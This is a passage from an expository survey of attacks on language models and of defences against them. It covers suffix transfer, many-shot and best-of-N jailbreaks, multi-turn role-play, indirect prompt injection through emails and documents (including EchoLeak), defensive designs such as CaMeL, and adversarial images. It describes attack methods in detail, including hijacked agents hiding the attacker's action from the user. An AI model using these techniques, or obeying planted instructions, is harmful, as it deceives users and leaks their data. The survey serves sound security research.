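measures how far the suffix moves the model away from refusing. Suppose the request alone scores 5 along the refusal direction and the request with the suffix scores 1. The push is then 4. Suffixes with a strong push transferred better, and requests that scored low to begin with were easier targets. Changes in other directions mattered less and varied by model. How similar two requests were in meaning explained less than 5% of the variation in whether a suffix for one worked on the other.

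A suffix thus seems to act mainly on refusal in general and hardly at all on the subject of the request, which would explain why one suffix can work for many requests. For it to work on another model, that model's refusals would have to react to the same tokens in a similar way, which is not guaranteed. These findings are correlations in models of at most 13 billion parameters, but Ball and colleagues also used them to make existing attacks more successful, which would not have been possible if the correlations were coincidental.

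More recent tests by Hofer and colleagues give the clearest picture of how attacks transfer from a small open model to commercial ones. They took GCG attacks that had worked at least sometimes on Qwen3-4B and tried them on other models. Attacks made for many tasks at once succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 36% on a Qwen model eight times as large and 30% on one with 235 billion parameters. They largely failed outside the Qwen family, succeeding 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of these models date from 2025. The target had to carry out a specific action, which is harder to force than prohibited text, but testing only attacks that had already worked favoured the attacker.

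### Models that generate by diffusion

Almost all this research concerns models that write from left to right. Some newer language models use diffusion instead, as many image generators do. They start with a blank answer and fill in many tokens at once over several rounds, so every part of the answer can influence every other part. An attacker who forces the first word of such an answer has less control over the rest than with a left-to-right model.

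Neyroud and Corley (2026), in *GCG Attack On A Diffusion LLM*, tried GCG on LLaDA, an open diffusion model. The loss is harder to calculate for LLaDA than for a left-to-right model, which gives the probability of a target in one run. The attacker has to blank out random parts of the target, see how well the model restores them and average the results. LLaDA's developers recommend 128 such samples, which would turn the 256,000 evaluations of a normal GCG search into almost 33 million. In Neyroud and Corley's tests, the loss was already erratic, and using fewer samples did not make it more so.

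Added suffixes mostly failed and often produced nonsense. Small changes to the request itself worked better, though they risked changing its meaning. The loss also predicted success poorly. In one set of ten candidates, the only one that got a harmful answer had the third-worst loss. The study shows that GCG needs adapting, but it doesn't show that diffusion models are safe, because it covered just 50 requests and a version of LLaDA without fine-tuning, and the researchers ran short of computing time.

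The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) likewise describes research in which jailbreaks for left-to-right models transferred poorly to diffusion models. It also lists an attack designed for diffusion models that succeeded 97% of the time on one of them, but that attack interferes with the half-finished answer, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do. By contrast, *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports that optimised prompts transferred both to diffusion models and to conventional commercial models. The studies used different attacks and targets, so the choice of prompts may explain why their results differ.

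Attackers can also use diffusion models. Because these models can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, an attacker can fix the answer and have the model supply a prompt that would lead to it. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) tests this as a way to produce attacks on other models without a separate search for each one. Neyroud and Corley briefly tried the idea against LLaDA without success.

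### Why gradients lost ground

In 2023, Zou and colleagues suspected that many existing safeguards might be insufficient against automated attacks, which were faster and more effective than manual ones. Two of those colleagues, Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, wrote a paper with others in 2025 in which they called gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable" and recommended methods that work directly on text.

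The gradient seems to contribute less to GCG's success than the method's design implies. Hofer and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen3-4B in its normal form, which uses the gradient to choose candidate token replacements, and again with replacements chosen at random, leaving everything else the same. The random version succeeded about 33% of the time and the normal one about 25%. The test covered only two of their four settings, but it suggests that much of GCG's success comes from trying many replacements and keeping the best.

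Searching in plain text also lets the attacker use what the target has learned about language. A sentence that gives a plausible reason for an action may work in many situations, while a string of odd tokens often depends on the exact text around it. Across all four settings, TAP's success rate against Qwen3-4B was 45% and GCG's was 24%. A TAP search took about 0.6 hours on average and a GCG search 1.5 hours, rising to 2.4 and 21.9 hours when the attack had to work for many tasks at once. TAP's prompts also kept more of their effect in a setting that neither search had used.

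The difference between GCG and TAP is larger against a commercial product, because GCG needs a substitute model and then depends on transfer, while TAP can query the product directly. Hofer and colleagues found GPT-5 hard to attack either way, with success rates below 1% for transferred GCG attacks and just under 5% for TAP. TAP's low average understates how widespread the weakness is, since its best version worked at least once on 30% of the combinations of user task and attack, though none of those combinations were in the setting left out of the search. An attacker who uses a substitute model has the advantage that the operator of the real product sees nothing until the finished attack arrives.

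Better algorithms could still change this ranking. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised new white-box attacks that clearly outperformed more than 30 existing methods. GCG's weakness therefore does not prove that access to the weights is of little use.

Skilled people remain ahead of both kinds of automated attack. Participants in the competition held by Nasr and colleagues collectively succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time on a selection of them. This compares one program with a crowd, so it doesn't show that a typical expert would beat the program, only that the program missed attacks that somebody could find. The search depends on a judge that can be wrong and on a language model to generate the approach.

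The second of these limits may shift as models improve. When Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker, TAP's success rate on Qwen3-4B rose only from 37% to 45% for single-task attacks, but from 11% to 45% for attacks that had to work across many tasks.

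## Attacks in ordinary language and by repeated attempts

Many jailbreaks are plain sentences that anyone could type, with no computed strings and no second model to write them. They fall into a few families, which attackers often combine:

- *Reframing the purpose.* The attacker gives a reason that would make the request acceptable, as the supposed English teacher did in BSI's example. The model has no way to check who is asking or why.
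- *Assigning a role.* The attacker asks for an answer from a character who would not refuse. This relies on the model's ability, learned from very varied texts, to write in almost any voice.
- *Changing language or encoding.* The attacker puts the request into a form that the model understands but its safety training hardly covered, which is a case of mismatched generalization.
- *Splitting a request.* The attacker asks several questions that are harmless separately and combines the answers. A model that judges each question by its own content may miss the harm in the combination.
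- *Escalating over several turns.* The conversation starts innocently and approaches the goal in small steps. The model's earlier answers are part of its input, and they make a similar next answer more likely.
- *Filling the context with examples.* The attacker shows the model many cases of the behaviour he wants before making the real request. This relies on *in-context learning*, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its input without any change to its weights.

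Natanzi and Tang trace these attacks to two causes, chatbots' training to follow instructions and the ambiguity of natural language. Developers can't simply remove either one, because both also make chatbots useful. For example, a chatbot that tutors language students needs to role-play, and one that translates needs to understand many languages.

It is hard to predict whether an attack that relies on a clever pretext will succeed. Attacks that rely on many examples or repeated attempts are easier to study, because researchers can increase the number and measure the effect.

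### More examples in one prompt

During 2023, the longest input that a language model could process grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tested whether prompts this long could override safety training. Each prompt contained invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with requests it should have refused, and ended with the real request.

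Five examples in the prompt had no effect on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. In one test, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, give undesirable answers to yes-or-no questions about personality. Claude's rate of harmful answers to malicious requests was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens.

If n is the number of examples and p the probability of a particular harmful answer, the results followed the law

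average of [ −log p ] = C × n^(−s) + K

C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, and s sets how fast the model learns from the examples. K is a floor that adding more examples cannot lower. If C is 20, s is 0.5 and K is zero, the right-hand side is 10 with four examples, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.005%. With 100 examples, it is 2, which corresponds to about 14%.

A defence can raise C or lower s, and the choice greatly affects how many examples the attacker needs. If training doubles C to 40, the attacker needs 400 examples instead of 100 to get back to 14%. If training instead halves s to 0.25, the attacker needs 10,000.

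In the experiments, safety training changed only C, whether it used ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or examples of the attack itself. Such training may be enough for a model that accepts only short inputs, but with longer inputs it postpones the problem. An attacker who adds a second technique can also lower C again.

A simple warning worked much better in the one test that Anil and colleagues reported. They put text cautioning the model against jailbreaks before and after the prompt. For prompts with 205 examples, this reduced the attack's success rate on requests involving deception from 61% to 2%, while putting sample refusals before the prompt reduced it only to 54%. They did not settle how much the warning would reduce the model's usefulness, and an attacker who knew about it might find a way around it.

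The same kind of law described how models learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, from examples. Anil and colleagues therefore suspect that the attack works through ordinary in-context learning, which would make it hard to block without damaging that ability. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family learned faster from the examples, so they were easier to attack this way. The examples did not have to match the subject of the final request, as long as they were varied. Examples of discrimination alone did not produce deceptive answers, but a mixture of examples on other subjects did.

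*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reports the same power law for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. We would expect something similar from the theorem by Wolf and colleagues, since each additional example makes it more likely that the text came from the badly behaved source.

### More attempts at one request

Adding examples changes the chance that a single attempt succeeds. An attacker can also try repeatedly, even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) automated this by randomly changing a request's letters and capitalization, sending each version to the model, and stopping at the first forbidden answer.

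The researchers used 159 harmful requests and up to 10,000 versions of each. The attack eventually succeeded on 89% of the requests with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers made each request only once and unaltered, Claude answered 0.6% of them and Gemini none. People checked every answer that the automatic judge had flagged, but they counted an answer as a success if it contained relevant information, even if it was incomplete. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date.

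The success rate rose according to another power law:

−log(success rate) = a × N^(−b)

Here N is the number of attempts per request. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000, so the left-hand side fell from 0.89 to 0.25. A curve through these two points has a b of about 0.28. If the curve continued, the success rate would reach about 88% after 100,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted such curves to the first 1,000 attempts and used them to predict the results after 10,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

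The random changes contributed more to the attack's success than the randomness in the model's own answers. After 500 attempts, altered requests succeeded 3.5 to 22 times as often as the same request repeated unaltered. When the researchers made the model always choose the most likely token, the attack's success rate fell by anywhere from less than one to 28 percentage points. They found no pattern in the altered requests that worked.

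### Why attempts do not add up as expected

Under the earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, an attack with a 0.1% chance per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts and is practically certain to succeed within 10,000. The observed curves rise much more slowly than the formula predicts at high success rates.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explained the difference using the data from Hughes and colleagues. The simple formula fitted the results for each single request, but because some requests were far harder than others, it did not fit the average over all of them.

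Suppose two sets of 100 requests each have an average success rate of 0.1% per attempt. In the first set, every request has a rate of 0.1%. In the second, ten requests have a rate of 0.91% and ninety have a rate of 0.01%.

| Attempts per request | Equally hard requests | Unequal requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 19% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 67% |

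Attacks on the ten easy requests soon succeed, leaving the attacker with almost only hard ones. Repeated failure on a request is therefore a sign that it is hard and that the next attempt is less likely to succeed than average. This means attempts across a mixed set of requests are not independent, even if attempts on each individual request are.

A power law results when there are enough very hard requests. After N attempts, the requests that have not yet succeeded are mostly those with a success rate below about 1/N. If the density of requests with a small success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1), the share with a rate below 1/N is proportional to N^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law for large N only if the difficulty of the requests has this form. One model in the data, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, did not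 follow the power law because every request succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no extremely hard ones to slow the curve.

Attempts can also depend on each other because they share a prompt. Hughes and colleagues took altered text prompts that had worked once and sent them again. On average, the prompts worked again 15% of the time with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 46% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates are far higher than those for a new random alteration of a prompt, but most of the prompts were not reliable attacks. An attacker who finds a working prompt has an answer to only one request, which is much less than a universal jailbreak provides.

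Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models both kinds of dependence with a formula borrowed from physics:

p = e^(−g − h/T)

Here g is the request's own barrier, h is an extra barrier that depends on the random version, and T sets how randomly the software picks tokens. If g is 3 and T is 1, a version with an h of 2 succeeds 0.7% of the time and one with an h of 0.5 succeeds 3% of the time. Repeating the second version is more likely to work, but an attacker who has seen only refusals can't tell which version is which.

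In this model, the variation in difficulty across requests doesn't produce an exact power law. The exponent b grows slowly with the number of attempts, so a curve fitted to only a few attempts will underestimate a persistent attacker's success. Biroli fitted the model to 100 variations per request and predicted the results for 10,000 on five open AI models. Most of his tests added noise to the AI model's internal representation of the text, which an ordinary user can't do, though he reports that his predictions also held for changes to letters. His claim also fits the older data, because the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were consistently too low for the AI models that were easiest to attack.

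Because requests differ in difficulty, a defence's average success rate is also a poor guide to its strength against repeated attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that, on one open model, a defence that stopped 99.8% of single attempts still failed on 12 of 100 requests within 100 attempts at each. Another stopped 95.6% of single attempts and failed on 10 requests. If all requests had been equally hard, those averages would have implied about 18 and 99 failures. The second defence let through far more attempts, but they were concentrated on a few requests.

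Both of these 2026 studies used open models released in 2024. They improve the theory of repeated attempts but don't show how often the attack would work on the leading commercial models of 2026.

### Attacks over several turns

Unlike random repetition, a conversation lets an attacker change approach after a refusal. In *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, compared single prompts with multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It gave each model 2,006 single prompts and analysed 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations. It tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product.

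The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on nine of the models. The single-prompt figures for the three Nova models are calculated from the differences in the report.

| Model | Single prompt | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
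| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused almost all attacks made in a single prompt but were several times more vulnerable in conversation. Amazon's three Nova models did better in conversation than on single prompts. Extra turns can't by themselves make a model safer, because an attacker could always open the conversation with the single prompt. The Nova results must therefore come partly from differences between the two sets of attacks, and the same differences may have widened the gaps for other models. The comparison shows that a good score on single prompts doesn't guarantee a good score in conversation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding turns.

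Role-play was the most successful of the five multi-turn strategies, at 29.9% across all models, and gradual escalation was the least successful, at 20.0%. The models differed far more than the strategies did, with a gap of at least 79 percentage points between the most and least vulnerable model for every strategy. Turning on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok, which fits the earlier evidence that reasoning helps a model resist attacks as long as the attacker can't see it.

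Conley and Chang caution that their prompts are not a sample of real use, since Cisco's team chose them partly because they were effective. They also used the success labels from Cisco's own testing without rechecking them. Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that models need outside protection, though that interest gave it little reason to publish the favourable results for Amazon. According to the trade news site CFO Dive, the same researchers found in November 2025 that open models were two to ten times as vulnerable to multi-turn attacks as to single prompts.

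### People and programs

In Nasr and colleagues' public competition, participants collectively found attacks that an automated search missed. But a competition is also a form of repeated attempts. If each of 500 people had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, the chance that at least one would succeed would be over 99%.

Success rates per attempt are more informative about individuals. In tests by Zaremba and colleagues, people needed an average of 11 to 23 attempts per success against o1-preview. The random method of Hughes and colleagues succeeded on half of its requests within 100 attempts against GPT-4o, at a cost of $9. The models and requests differed, so we can't use these figures to rank people against programs. They do suggest that cheap attempts can make up for a program's lack of skill.

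## Instructions hidden in documents, web pages and emails

In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the user. Refusal training offers little protection, because the planted request need not be harmful in itself. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. Text planted in a marketing email instructs the assistant to mark a message about an important contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. People often want messages marked as read, so an assistant that refused to do it would be of little use. In this case, the action is harmful only because the user didn't ask for it. To resist the attack, the model has to work out who is making a request as well as what the request is.

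### One stream of text

In BSI's example, a datasheet contains a hidden sentence promoting an app. When a teenager asks an assistant about the datasheet, the application combines the system prompt, the question and all 20 pages into one input, and the model computes its answer from all of it. The hidden sentence resembles the instructions the model has learned to follow, so the model becomes more likely to recommend the app. The teenager then takes the recommendation for the assistant's own assessment. If the assistant could also install apps, it might install this one before the teenager had read anything.

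Vassilev and colleagues explain that hidden instructions can work because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. They compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. Applications use SQL, a language, to send commands to a database. Suppose a library's website inserts whatever a visitor types into a command that looks up a book title. If the visitor types a piece of SQL, the database may execute it and reveal or delete other records. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database treats the text as a title to look up even if it contains SQL.

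In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warns that comparing the two attacks can mislead developers into expecting a similar fix. Developers can enforce the distinction between commands and values in a database because it processes them differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. In his example, a recruitment system asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden an instruction to approve him for interview. The developer can tell the model to treat the CV only as data, but this warning is just more text in the same input. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

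He suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges for them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises developers to limit the damage a confused model can do.

### When the model can act

Kai Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, a year after the term "prompt injection" appeared. Vassilev and colleagues cite that work for several attacks on models that can search the web or handle email. A planted instruction can send the model to another page with further instructions. It can also make a chatbot get personal information, such as a name, from the user and pass it on. A malicious email could tell an assistant to send similar emails to all the user's contacts, so that the attack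 spreads like a computer worm.

An *agent* is a system that runs a model repeatedly. The model selects a tool, the software runs it, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Each round can bring in more text that outsiders control and can end in an action. The user usually looks only at the final answer. Many agents show a log of the tools they used, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to check effectively. A hijacked agent can therefore carry out both the user's task and the attacker's but report only the user's.

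Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's emails and files. They called it EchoLeak. An attacker outside the company could email planted instructions to an employee. When Copilot retrieved that email while answering a question, the instructions made it collect confidential data and include the data in a web request the attacker could see. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, reports that the employee did not have to click on anything and that the email got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting prompt injections.

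Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, in its official entry, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). Microsoft assigned that score, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave the flaw only 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers.

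The same analysis describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research function when a user had connected it to Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from the provider's systems, so a company monitoring only its own computers and browsers might not have noticed. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. Both cases show that the attack worked on real products, but neither shows that criminals used it.

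### How often the attacks work

Dziemian and colleagues held a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran it with support from AI developers and government institutes in Britain and the US. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out the attacker's action and gave a final answer that concealed it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the answer.

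The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.8% for agents that used tools such as email or shopping systems, 3.1% for agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% for coding agents. A model's general ability was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded against Gemini almost twice as often.

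These rates understate how often the agents obeyed the attacker, because an attack counted only if it was also concealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its answer passed the judge in about 53% of those, which gives the 8.5%. When Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the action, its answer passed the judge about 24% of the time, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts.

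Participants in the study by Dziemian and colleagues could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Someone who emails a stranger's assistant knows much less. The researchers therefore regard their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. But the success rates are averages across participants of very different skill, so an expert under the same conditions could do better. Even Claude Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

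Attacks that had succeeded against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, were the most likely to work on other models. The researchers tried 44 of these attacks, which worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses therefore has good reason to develop attacks against a well-defended one.

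The success rate for a single attempt also understates what a persistent attacker can achieve. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes another Gray Swan test, in which strong attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the rate rose more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent and the targets equally hard.

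By July 2026, Anthropic's newer models did considerably better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injections:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
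| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

An attacker with one attempt had a 0.2% chance of success against Claude Opus 5. Anthropic published these figures about its own product, but an outside company built the test.

The ranking can change with the setting. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a web browser. Attacks on Claude Opus 5 worked 3.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for Claude Sonnet 5, which had done worse than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic then added two protective layers to Claude Opus 5, one that scans incoming content for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. With both layers on, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios. This is a strong result, but it doesn't rule out rare failures. If 2% of all possible scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample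 of 129 would have a 7% chance of including none.

According to VentureBeat, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in a coding environment on 7.03% of single attempts, and on 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

Comparisons between companies' models need particular care. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan took 85 recorded sessions of real agents, had Shade plant an instruction in each, and let the model under test continue the session. A model may behave oddly when it continues another model's session. Gray Swan had also trained Shade against Claude models, so its attacks may work better against Claude than against competing models and make those models look safer than they are.

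### Marking untrusted text and ranking its sources

The simplest defence is to tell the model which text comes from outside. For example, an application can put a datasheet between two tags and use the system prompt to tell the model to analyse everything between them but never follow instructions found there. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions Microsoft's version, called *spotlighting*, and David C cites Microsoft's research as evidence that marking outside text makes injections harder.

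Tags add only a few tokens, and the model can still use all the information in the document. But they don't guarantee protection, because the model may still follow instructions inside them. In the competition, imitating the formatting that separates parts of an input was among the most successful strategies against both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. An application can prevent exact copies by choosing markers that an outsider can't guess, but persuasive text between the markers can still influence the model.

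Developers can also train a model to rank its sources of instruction, usually with the system prompt first, then the user, then documents and tool results. They train it on inputs in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher-ranked one, and reward it for following the higher one. In the datasheet example, a model trained this way should answer the teenager's question and treat the planted sentence as part of the document.

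Users sometimes want the model to follow instructions in a document. Someone may ask an assistant to book the hotel that a colleague recommends in an email, or to set up a program according to its manual. A model that ignored every outside instruction could do neither. Training therefore has to teach the model to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and the model can still follow one that doesn't or ignore one that does. Like safety training, this training makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

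How well such training works depends on the attacks used in it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained by self-play to find weaknesses before release. It also reports that OpenAI's latest models scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to be informative. In the same month, attackers still had a 20% chance of succeeding against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, so good results on common tests are weak evidence of security.

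Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training agents on more injections left them easier to hijack. He warns that a large collection may consist mostly of one attack repeated. This could happen with data from the competition, where one participant contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A developer who counted these as 63 different attacks would greatly overestimate the variety of the training data.

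### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Vassilev and colleagues believe no existing measure protects fully against injections, so they suggest designing applications on the assumption that injections will sometimes succeed. An application can use several models with different permissions, or let a model receive outside data only through a narrow interface.

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, developed this idea in CaMeL (2025), which David C calls one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection by design. One model plans the task and a second processes untrusted text. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the date of the team lunch in Anna's email and add it to the calendar. The planning model receives only this request and writes a short program that opens the email, extracts a date and creates a calendar entry. The second model extracts the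 date but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, it has no effect, because forwarding is not in the program and the model that processes the email can't add it. The attacker can still supply a wrong date, so the lunch may be scheduled for the wrong day.

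This design restores some of the security of parameterised queries. The program is complete before any untrusted text arrives, and ordinary software keeps instructions separate from data, which a language model can't guarantee. If the software and its rules are correct, planted text can't add an action to the plan, but it can still affect the content of an answer. For example, text planted in a datasheet could lead an assistant to recommend a bad app, but it couldn't make the assistant install the app unless the plan included that step.

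This approach reduces flexibility. Nobody can write a complete plan for "deal with whatever my colleagues ask for in today's emails" without knowing what the emails contain, so the user would have to approve additional steps or do without them. Developers also have to decide in advance which data may go to which tool, and rules that are too strict block legitimate tasks.

Microsoft's FIDES uses *information flow control*, which labels each piece of data with its origin or confidentiality and applies the same label to anything derived from it. If a summary draws on both a stranger's email and a confidential contract, the software can then refuse to send it outside the company. PYMNTS describes FIDES as a deterministic defence, since a fixed rule makes the decision regardless of how the email is worded. As with CaMeL, the protection depends on the quality of the labels and rules, and strict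 rules prevent some useful combinations of data.

David C recommends an even simpler principle, taken from a discussion between software developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that has opened a stranger's email would then have no more access to company files than the stranger has. This rule would have prevented EchoLeak, which required Copilot to have access to both the outsider's email and the confidential data. But it would also have prevented employees from using Copilot to compare a customer's email with internal records.

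BSI combines several of these measures in *Evasion Attacks on LLMs*, its guide from November 2025. Paganini describes it as written for developers and for IT managers in companies and public authorities. According to ayedo's *BSI*, a summary on a software company's blog, the recommended baseline has three parts:

- minimal privileges for the actions a model can take
- labels for data and actions, together with reasoning about them
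- structured prompts

Structured prompts mark the different parts of the input, and minimal privileges limit the damage when the marking fails. According to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Evasion Attacks on LLMs* (2026), the guide combines such countermeasures with design patterns for the whole system. The Decoder reports BSI's warning that even leading providers have difficulty defending against these attacks.

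In May 2026, BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, published *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust*, which recommends limiting deployed systems' access rights, making their decisions transparent and having people supervise critical ones. Supervision works best before an action takes place, because a hijacked agent may leave the action out of its final report. It also takes time, so it suits payments and deletions better than routine steps.

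David C also advises operators to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine an injection, so operators may be able to detect them from a series of failed tool calls before an attack succeeds. If an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for the task.

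## Attacks through images and sound, and on image generators

Unlike words, pixels can be changed gradually, so the small computed perturbations used to fool image classifiers also work on language models that accept images. There, they steer the text the model generates instead of changing a classifier's label.

### How a picture steers text

Many vision-language models, which process pictures and write text, have three parts. A vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, a small connecting network converts these lists into the format of token embeddings, and a language model processes them together with the user's words. Every step is a smooth calculation, so an attacker with the weights can compute how each pixel affects the probability of each output token. Any user can then upload a picture that has much the same effect as adjusting the embeddings directly, which a chatbot's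 text input doesn't allow.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, write the attacker's aim in a form close to the old one:

find d, with no pixel changed by more than e, so that f(x + d, p) ≈ y

Here x is the original picture, p is the accompanying question, f(x + d, p) is the model's answer, and y is the content the attacker wants. The sign ≈ means "agrees in meaning with". The limit e is the same as for classifiers, but a judge has to decide whether the answer describes y or what the picture actually shows. As with text attacks, the search uses a proxy for that judgement, such as the probability of a fixed text.

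NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* gives a simple example. The small open model PaliGemma 2 receives a picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?". The attacker can alter the picture but not the question. Before choosing a token, the model gives each one a score, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The attacker changes the pixels to increase

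score("go") − score("stop")

After four steps, "stop" was still about 3.7 times as likely as "go". After eight steps, "go" was 66 times as likely as "stop", and after 20 steps it was about 3,400 times as likely.

A traditional classifier for this task might have only two labels, "stop" and "go", so its designers would know the worst possible error. PaliGemma 2 effectively has as many labels as tokens. When NVIDIA repeated the attack with a different target, the model output "eject". A program written to receive one of two words may have no rule for a third, so NVIDIA advises developers to check how the rest of the system handles unexpected output.

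Attackers who can't alter a whole picture may still control part of it, such as a banner ad on a web page that an agent processes as a screenshot. They can then optimise only those pixels. Such a patch will probably fail if it is printed as a sticker, because its effect depends on exact placement, lighting and camera noise. Training the patch on shifted, rotated and brightened versions makes it more reliable. A patch captured in a screenshot isn't affected by lighting or camera noise, though its position can still vary. If no person is watching the screen, the attacker has no reason to keep the change small.

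Attackers can also put written words in a picture. This needs no gradient, and a filter that checks only typed text will miss them.

### The first jailbreaks by picture

In 2023, two groups used altered images to bypass safety training. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) adjusted an image of random noise for up to 500 steps to make the model begin its answer with a chosen offensive phrase. They set no meaningful limit on how much the image could change. The attack worked every time on all four systems they tested: LLaVA, LLaMA Adapter and two versions of Mini GPT-4. LLaVA needed about a fifth to a third as much change as the others, although all four connect images to text in a similar way.

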